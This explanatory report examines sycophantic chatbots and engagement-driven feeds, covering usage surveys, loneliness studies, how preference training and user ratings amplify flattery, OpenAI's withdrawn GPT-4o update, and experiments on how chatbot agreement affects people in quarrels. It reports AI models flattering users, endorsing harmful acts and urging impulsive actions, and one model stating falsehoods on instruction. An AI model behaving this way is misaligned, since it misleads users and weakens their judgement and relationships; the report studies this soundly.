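# Heavy use of validating chatbots and algorithmic feeds: effects on beliefs, isolation, compulsive use and who gains economically

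## What are validating chatbots and engagement-driven feeds, and what is the worry about them?

Validating chatbots are conversational AI programs that tend to agree with, praise or reassure their users. Engagement-driven feeds are streams of posts or videos that an algorithm selects and orders for each user to hold their attention. Both are now ordinary consumer products. The worry is that heavy users become more certain of what they already believe, see less of other people and find it hard to stop using these products, while other people receive the economic gains from AI.

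### The products and the terms

A companion chatbot is one that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. On Character.ai, for example, a user picks or writes a character and tells it about their day. People use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT mostly for information, writing, advice and work. The line between the two is blurry because people also confide in ChatGPT, for example by asking whether it was unreasonable to skip a cousin's wedding, but the evidence on them differs enough to discuss them separately. A feed shows people content without their having to type anything. TikTok's main page plays one short video after another, and how long a user spends on each helps determine what comes next.

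Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. It can be about facts, as when a chatbot drops its correct warning about mixing a medicine with alcohol because the user insists it is safe. Social sycophancy is affirmation of the user's actions, outlook or self-image, such as praising a user for skipping a cousin's wedding when a candid friend would have brought up the cousin's feelings. Researchers find this kind harder to measure because there is no agreed correct answer to check the response against. A feed can offer similar validation by showing users mostly people who think like them. One suspected cause of both is engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase clicks, replies, time spent or return visits.

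Loneliness is the feeling of having less company, or less satisfying company, than one wants, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Social isolation means having little contact with other people, whether or not one minds. A student in a crowded dormitory may be lonely, and a widower who sees his daughter once a week may be isolated but content. Displacement occurs when a product takes up time a person would have spent with other people, or provides help they would have gotten from them.

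Writers often use several terms for attachment to a product interchangeably. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that being unable to use it causes distress. Problematic use means scoring high on a questionnaire about loss of control and resulting harm. Compulsive use means continuing to use a product despite wanting to cut down, which need not amount to a diagnosed addiction. Heavy use differs from all three, since someone who spends four hours a day with an assistant because an employer expects it may have no trouble stopping.

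### Four claims in a chain

The worry sounds like one story, but it contains four claims:

1. The products validate their users: chatbots by agreeing and praising, feeds by serving up more of what each user already responds to.
2. Validation makes people surer of their beliefs, and it brings them back for more.
3. Heavy use takes the place of time with other people and becomes hard to control.
4. Heavy users lose skills, grades or pay, while technology companies and other people collect the gains.

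Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. A chatbot may constantly flatter users who discount the flattery. An assistant that isn't sycophantic could still replace some human contact, because a worker who gets a good answer from it no longer asks a colleague. Someone might lose control of their feed use and keep a well-paid job, and a worker can lose income to automation without ever using a chatbot. The economic claim also depends on what counts as a gain, since people who pay nothing for a product may still benefit from it. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for what a product is worth to its users beyond the price they pay.

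Evidence for one link therefore does little to support the next, and the full story requires all four to hold in the same people. If each link had a 70% chance of holding for a given heavy user, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold for about 24% of such users. The 70% is invented, but the calculation is a reason to be cautious about accounts that thoroughly establish sycophancy and then assume the other links. The separate harms are no smaller for this, since compulsive use is bad for a person whatever happens to their wages.

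### How many people use these products, and for what

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had more than one billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* by its finance chief, Friar (2026). By December the company was reporting 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that this count can include the same person twice if they have two accounts, or use two devices without an account. The true number of people is therefore somewhat lower, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

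Surveys count people directly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, 24% used them daily and 4% "almost constantly". ChatGPT reached 44% of adults and Character.ai 3%. The purposes were mostly practical:

| Purpose | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
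|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

In the same survey, adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults in general to have turned to chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Pew also surveyed US teenagers and found that about 12% turned to AI for emotional support and 16% used it for casual conversation (Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

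Records of actual conversations give a lower figure for personal matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, using the preceding messages as context, so no researcher read them. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. An earlier ranking put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but it was compiled by hand from posts on sites such as Reddit, where people presumably write more about striking conversations than about routine tasks.

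The worry could concern many people even though the figure is only 1.9% of messages. Consumer accounts were sending some 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so 1.9% is roughly 50 million a day. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, also left out deleted conversations, logged-out users and anyone who gave an age under 18, which may well have excluded some of the more intimate use. They did not cover companion apps. Most importantly, they counted topics, and a chatbot can flatter a business plan or a diagnosis as easily as a love affair. The 1.9% is therefore a fair guide to how much of ChatGPT's traffic is about relationships and feelings, but not an upper limit on how much validation users receive.

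Newer counts suggest somewhat more personal use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, collected conversations from people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and found relationships or personal reflection in 3.2% of them. The sample is small and was selected differently, so this is weak evidence of a rise. In the data of Chatterji and colleagues, messages unrelated to work had already grown from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work share kept falling until December 2025 in a further OpenAI sample of 100,000 conversations. "Personal" here includes recipes and homework. Part of the fall in the work share may also reflect workers moving to company accounts, which are left out of OpenAI's *Signals individual data*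 (2026), the series that now runs to September 2026.

Time spent on chatbots is very uneven, so averages are a poor guide to heavy use. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the app-analytics firm Apptopia, reports that the heaviest tenth of ChatGPT's users averaged 139 minutes a day in December 2025, slightly less than in June. Fortune (2026), using Apptopia's data, reported that daily users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, averaged 34.7 minutes a day in January, the highest of any chatbot app in the comparison. If ChatGPT's average was no higher than that, its heaviest tenth accounted for at least two-fifths of all the minutes spent on it.

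People also use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. This could be because validation brought them back, or because they kept finding new uses. The number of different tasks they had tried doubled over the same months.

Feeds reach more people than chatbots do and probably take up more of the average adult's day. *From apps to AI search* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that UK adults spend four and a half hours a day online. Digital Watch's *Ofcom finds Google and Meta dominate UK online time* reports that they spend 51 minutes a day on YouTube, 43 on Facebook (including Messenger) and 20 on Instagram. Some of that time goes to looking up specific videos or messaging people rather than watching feeds. In a given month,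 97% of adults used at least one service owned by Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram.

### More time alone, without a matching rise in loneliness

Americans were spending less time together well before chatbots arrived. Thompson (2025) reported in *The Anti-Social Century* that in-person socialising fell by more than 20% between 2003 and 2023, and by more than 35% among unmarried men and people under 25, based on the American Time Use Survey, an annual government study. Time alone jumped during the pandemic, but was even higher in 2023 than in 2021. "Alone" here means being the only person in the room, even if on the phone to a friend.

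Loneliness has not followed the same trend. Thompson cites a 2021 study of a standard loneliness questionnaire, which concluded that talk of an epidemic "seems exaggerated", and a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who felt lonely for much of the previous day dropped by about a third from 2021 to 2023. Much of that drop may be recovery from the pandemic, since the comparison starts during it. Young people are an exception and are lonelier than they used to be. Thompson thinks the flat trend is a bad sign because loneliness should push people to seek company and apparently no longer does. A more optimistic explanation is that many people like spending their evenings at home, and the national averages are consistent with both explanations.

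Chatbots can have contributed very little to any of this, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and only 18% of US adults had ever used it by July 2023, according to Pew. Feeds are a more plausible contributor because they are older, but Thompson traces the retreat into the home back through television and the car, and smartphones alone can't explain a trend that started in the 1960s.

In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 72% of chatbot users said the tools neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. Americans are more pessimistic about other people's use. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reported a later Pew survey in which 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt those who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they did more to help. Neither survey is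 strong evidence of cause, because even users cannot observe how much contact they would have had with other people without the chatbot.

### How to read the studies

Suppose researchers survey a thousand adults and find that people who talk to a chatbot for two hours a day score higher on loneliness than people who rarely use one. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have already been lonely and gone looking for something to talk to. Some other circumstance may also have caused both. For example, a person who has just moved to a new city for work has few friends nearby and many free evenings. All three explanations would produce the same correlation, and each may be true of different people in the survey. Following people over months helps by showing whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but a third factor, such as the move, could still have caused both.

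Random assignment can separate a product's effects from differences that already existed between users and non-users. If a coin toss determines who uses the product, recent movers, shy people, night-shift workers and people with traits that nobody thought to measure end up in both groups in about equal numbers. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce then comes from the assignment. For products that people already use, researchers often run deactivation experiments, in which they randomly choose some users to give up the product for a time and compare them with users who keep it.

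Zhao and colleagues ran such a trial with 625 ChatGPT users. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day, and loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The p-value was 0.028, which means that if giving up AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. If this was an ordinary two-sided test, the plausible range is roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. Randomisation does not solve two other problems. Participants knew which group they were in, which can affect their answers, although the one-day break for the comparison group was partly a remedy for this. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people most attached to it.

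A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people differ on an outcome. If a loneliness questionnaire has an average score of 50 and an SD of 10, about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60, and a fall of 0.1 SD is one point. That fall would move a person from the middle of the ranking to about 46th out of 100, counting from the least lonely. Most people would not notice such a change in themselves or in a friend.

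A small average effect can still matter across a large population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's rises by 0.1 SD, the share of people above a severe threshold, set two SDs above the old average, goes from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among 100 million users, that is about 600,000 more people with severe scores. The same average could also occur if one user in ten rose by a full SD, which that person would notice, and the rest didn't change at all.

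## Why do chatbots and feeds tell people what they want to hear?

Companies tune chatbots and feeds using records of what people responded well to, and people often respond well to agreement. A chatbot learns mostly from the pooled judgements of many people, so it tends to validate all its users in much the same way, while a feed learns from each user's own behaviour, so what it shows differs from person to person.

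### How preference training can reward flattery

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage known as pretraining. The developer then gives it examples of good answers to imitate. Preference training usually follows, in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Say a user has shared a mediocre poem. Answer A praises it warmly, while answer B is friendly but points out that the second verse doesn't scan.
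2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score that predicts which one raters will pick.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, it can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The usual formula linking scores to choices is:

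P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. If raters pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20.

In the third step, a number called beta sets how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp(gap/beta). With beta at 0.1, that is exp(2), or about 7.4. A chatbot that began with an even chance of flattering the poet therefore ends up doing so about 88% of the time, even though the raters favored flattery by only 55 to 45.

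| Beta | Chance of flattery if it started at 50% | Chance of flattery if it started at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 74% |

The example allows only two answers, and it assumes that the reward model captures the raters' choices perfectly, that tuning reaches the mathematical optimum and that nothing else affects the score. Real developers have limited data and combine several signals, including some for accuracy and safety, so 88% isn't an estimate for any actual chatbot.

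In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light tuning makes a chatbot agree more with a user's false belief if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training). Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose a user wrongly blames their tiredness on a new medicine, and the chatbot could give one honest answer or any of ten equally likely agreeable ones. Nine of the ten beat the honest answer 55% of the time. The tenth also tells the user to stop the medicine at once, and wins only 5% of the time. That answer pulls the average reward for agreement slightly below the reward for honesty, so light tuning would reduce agreement. Heavy tuning, with beta at 0.1, would all but eliminate the dangerous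 answer and make the other nine much more common, so agreement would increase.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Corrections scored higher on most questions, a better result than the usual account of preference training would suggest, but training a chatbot on these scores would still reward it for endorsing many errors.

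The same researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the same procedure had opposite effects depending on the reward gap. However, all of these questions had correct answers. When someone asks about a poem or a quarrel with a cousin, there is no correct answer, so there is less to offset the appeal of praise in a reward model's scores.

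Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments in which participants consistently rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and more trustworthy. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, as happens with a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

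### Some deference comes before preference training

Preference training can't be the whole explanation. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of openly available models from 30 lines of development, from early pretraining to release. They gave each version a short account of a moral situation, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree and asked the model for a second.

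In most of the 30 lines, models were already giving way to the user before the developers began training on example answers or preferences. For example, at the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, a contrary opinion from the user made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon the verdict than a neutral remark did. The developers then added instruction data to the training text, and this gap reached 59 points within 2,000 training steps. Across the lines, the later stages typically changed the gap by about 11 points, in either direction.

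The later stages had more influence on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for Tülu-3 8B. Using the model's own version from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model that other developers had trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. An auditor therefore can't assume that two chatbots built on the same base model will give way on the same questions. Commercial chatbots may differ from these models, most of which are far smaller, and giving way on a verdict isn't the same as praising someone. Still, if preference training can lower deference as well as raise it, how much a chatbot defers depends heavily on what its developer chooses to reward.

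### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full withdrawal the next day, which took about 24 hours.

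OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

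A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose flattery scores 0.1 lower than honesty on the primary signal and 0.2 higher on user ratings. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total, flattery ends up 0.04 behind, and with beta at 0.1 the chance of flattery falls from 50% to 40%. If the scores stay the same but the two signals count equally, flattery ends up 0.05 ahead and its chance rises from 50% to 62%.

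OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. It generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

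This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and several changes went out together, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The A/B test is more informative, because users' approval in it helped persuade OpenAI to release a model that it began withdrawing three days after the rollout finished. A company can evidently end up with a sycophantic product by trusting its satisfaction figures, even if nobody wanted one.

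### What memory and personalisation may add

Memory lets a chatbot agree with opinions a user expressed in earlier conversations. Suppose a user told ChatGPT in March that their sister is selfish, and in June asks how to reply to the sister's request for a loan. The June message contains no opinion to agree with, but if ChatGPT has saved a note about the sister, it can still take the user's side. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues would extend to this case, because they treat earlier messages as part of the request and allow for a user's stance to build up over many of them.

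Memory could also make the advice more honest, for instance if the chatbot recalls that the sister lent the user money last year. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Personalisation could reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on what users choose. One of OpenAI's responses to the GPT-4o episode was to promise users more control, including a choice of several default personalities. Users can ask for blunt criticism or pick the most encouraging personality, and those who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to ask for one.

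### How a feed decides what comes first

A feed has far more posts available than anyone could read, and has to put them in order. A common method is to predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions, multiply each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and add up the results:

Score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

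Real systems include more actions, such as sharing a post or watching a video to the end. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| A rant about cyclists | 4% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |

The rant comes first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like the photo. The photo would come first if a comment counted for fewer than three likes, so the order depends on a business decision about how much a comment counts. The formula also counts every comment equally, whatever its content, so a user who writes "this is nonsense" under the rant becomes more likely to see another rant.

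Feeds promote posts that get a reaction, whether or not the user agrees with them, so they validate users less reliably than sycophantic chatbots do. A user who mostly responds to posts they agree with will see more of those, but one who often argues with posts will see more to argue with.

### What people choose and what they say they want

Chatbots and feeds both treat people's immediate reactions as a sign of what they want, but those reactions often differ from what people say they want. A writer may sincerely ask for honest criticism of a novel and then give a thumbs-up to the answer that calls it ready for publication. Chardon-Boucaud (2025), in *The Attention Economy in the Digital Age*, a French Treasury paper, notes a similar gap with online services: people readily accept a free service they can use right away and give less thought to what happens to their data and attention, sometimes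 despite their stated intentions.

What people say they want is not always what they really want. Someone who claims to want documentaries but watches cookery clips after a long shift may simply need a rest, and people sometimes tell researchers what they think they ought to want. Ratings of advice have a more specific weakness because users give them before the advice has had any consequences. A user who asks whether to send their manager an angry email can approve of an encouraging answer in the evening and regret it the next day. A company could ask again a week later, but fewer people would reply, and it would be harder to connect their satisfaction to any one answer. Short-term ratings are plentiful and cost little to collect, which probably explains much of their appeal to developers.

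### Commercial reasons for and against validation

The incentive is clearest for products funded by advertising. Chardon-Boucaud explains that the longer people spend on a platform, the more advertisements it shows them and the more money it makes. This gives platforms a reason to pick the content most likely to keep each person online, and to add features such as infinite scrolling. Few users pay to avoid the advertisements. In April 2024, about 100 million of YouTube's 2.5 billion users (4%) were paying subscribers.

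A chatbot subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and longer conversations cost the company more in computing. The company needs subscribers not to cancel. Validation helps with that if it makes people fond of the product, but so does accurate help with tasks such as tax returns. Advertising would bring a chatbot's incentives closer to those of a feed, and the Axios report linked growth in personal use of ChatGPT to better prospects for advertising.

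Retention can also affect training and release decisions without anyone setting out to flatter users. The A/B tests that OpenAI described for new models track usage patterns as well as ratings. If people come back more often to a model that agrees with them, that model will have better usage figures. None of this shows that a company has deliberately made its chatbot sycophantic to increase revenue, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is some evidence that it did not do so in that case.

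Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid sycophancy. The GPT-4o update publicly embarrassed OpenAI. Bereaved families have sued both OpenAI and Character.ai, alleging that their chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide, and the legal costs could exceed the income from many devoted users. Business customers may create the steadiest pressure against sycophancy, because a firm that uses an assistant to review contracts or code loses money when the assistant approves a mistake. If the same model serves consumers, they also benefit from its being less sycophantic.

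These pressures vary by product. Business customers care about factual errors but have less reason to mind if an assistant tells people they were right to skip a cousin's wedding, so their influence probably reduces factual sycophancy more than social sycophancy. Companion apps have few business customers, and their users come for warmth. Feeds are somewhat protected from losing dissatisfied users because, as Chardon-Boucaud points out, a social network is worth more to each person the more people are on it. Leaving Facebook can mean losing touch with relatives, whereas switching assistants takes a few minutes. That ease of switching could make assistants less flattering or more so, depending on whether people leave because of flattery or because of the lack of it.

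### How sycophantic are the newest models?

The companies' own tests mostly show improvement. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table of published results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o. For its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the table lists 5.2 for the standard version and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. GPT-5 is now an old model, so these figures show only that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy on a test it is trying to do well on.

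More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Other Claude models played the user and set up situations in about 4,100 sessions, and a Claude model scored each session on several dozen traits. One was sycophancy, which Anthropic defined as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. The new model was less sycophantic overall than the company's earlier ones.

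This result is useful for comparing Claude models with each other, but it doesn't measure how often Claude flatters people in ordinary use. Anthropic wrote most of the scenarios to probe for unusual behaviour, and averaged the scores over all of them, including many in which flattery would hardly come up. It also acknowledges limited coverage of very long conversations, which matter most for heavy users. The judge was a model from the same family as the one it scored, so the two may have similar thresholds for excessive praise.

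OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, covers the related problem of emotional reliance. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and it must not present itself to users under 18 as a substitute for real-world relationships. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, Astra followed the emotional reliance rules for teenagers better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is at most indirect evidence about sycophancy, because a model could pass such a test and still overpraise a business plan.

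Independent evidence is less encouraging. A Russian news article from November 2026, by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports on a study by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. They collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and tested the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. Developers have had years to train against these published prompts, which makes an increase more surprising. But sycophancy was only one of the 50 quirks, so the finding may depend heavily on how the original paper tested for it.

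Both sets of results can be correct, because tests of sycophancy measure different things. Syco-bench, an independent test from 2025, measures four: whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own, and plays along with delusional statements. Scores on the four parts were only weakly related, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. Anthropic's card contains a similar mismatch. The model that flattered users less was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a product's instructions told it to make claims it had elsewhere treated as false, it complied more often than they did, provided the harm seemed low. Users of an app built on that model could therefore get less unprompted flattery but still be told a falsehood that the app's developer had asked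 for.

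## Does agreement from a chatbot change people's judgement?

Agreement from a chatbot changes people's judgement, at least in the minutes after a conversation. People whose chatbot takes their side in a quarrel are more confident afterwards that they were right than people whose chatbot criticises them. This comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people with worse judgement than no chatbot. In the broadest experiment on that question so far, AI advice moved people away from their first inclinations, even though the chatbot tended to favour those inclinations.

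### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models responded to 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. They also responded to 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. In every post selected, readers had voted that the poster did. A language model then checked whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

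On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues plot each model's difference from that figure. The differences average 48. Read as percentage points, that would put the average model at about 87% on these requests, rather than the 58% that a 48% increase would give.

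The endorsement rates leave out responses that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The median model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A model that took a position on that many and endorsed 47% of them, the average rate, would have explicitly endorsed about a tenth of the whole set. But a chatbot that offers practical help without objecting can also seem to approve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same paper that their findings held when they counted this implicit approval.

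In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that agreement had affected the participants in the experiments but questioned the method used to compare chatbots with people. The human advice came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. Meng argued that such sources may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where they are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

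Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that the right comparison depends on what role people expect a chatbot to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because users often see chatbots as neutral. They also got similar results using paid online workers' judgements, and agreed that nobody yet knows how chatbots compare with close friends.

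Meng has a point about the size of the gap. A user's sister might well side with them as often as a chatbot does. The human endorsement rate for the Reddit posts is also zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the community had condemned. A single reader would probably have sided with some of the posters. But this dispute over how unusual chatbots are doesn't affect the experiments on what agreement does to people, which assigned agreement at random.

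Developers have since replaced the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The best evidence on their successors is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages about economic decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message mentioned which way the user was leaning, and every model raised more arguments for that inclination than against it. This slant had not changed significantly since 2024. A one-sided list of arguments about saving money is not the same as approval of a forged signature, so although models still tend to favour the user, the rates that Cheng and colleagues found may well have changed.

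### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Preregistration means they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand, which left them less freedom to pick out flattering results.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, Reddit users had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it, without knowing how the Reddit users had voted. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated how far they felt "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right.

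In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in a live, eight-turn chat. The researchers wanted ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, and gave four examples of common conflicts to help participants recall one. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised the participant's behaviour. The endorsing version did so about as often as leading commercial models do.

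The table shows how people who received agreement differed from people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, AI label varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
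| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

In the live chat, people's ratings of how right they felt averaged roughly 5.2 after the chatbot agreed with them and 4.2 after it criticised them. Their willingness to repair the relationship averaged about 4.4 after agreement and 4.9 after criticism. These effects are large for a single conversation, but smaller than those for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know a lot about their own quarrels and made up their minds long ago.

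Participants' messages to the other person showed the same pattern. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism and in 50% after agreement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. For example, a user who cancelled dinner with a friend at the last minute might read several sentences about their own need for rest and none about the effect on the friend.

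These experiments had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot and no group that talked to none. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Without such groups, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from agreement and how much from criticism. For instance, if people in the live study would have scored 4.7 without talking to a chatbot, half of the one-point gap would come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves more.

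A later experiment gives some support to this reading, that the gap between endorsement and criticism overstates the effect of endorsement alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people who discussed conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This evidence is limited because blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of feeling in the right, since both people can be at fault. Also, if people hear neutral replies as approval, the two groups in effect received similar messages.

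Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. People often intend to apologise and never do, so the effect on actual apologies could be smaller. But there is some evidence that people act on what chatbots tell them. In an experiment by Luettgau and others, cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships.

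### Why a neutral tone and an AI label did not help

Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. They tested both endorsing and critical replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. Making a chatbot sound colder would therefore probably not solve the problem if it kept endorsing people.

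Labelling replies as AI-written did no better. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it influenced them just as much. The label gave them no information about the other person's side of the story.

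Agreement affected people more strongly when they thought their adviser was objective. Participants often called the endorsing chatbots "objective" or "fair", even when the chatbots had only repeated the participants' own views. This is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion, because a user who trusts it to be impartial has less reason to discount its approval.

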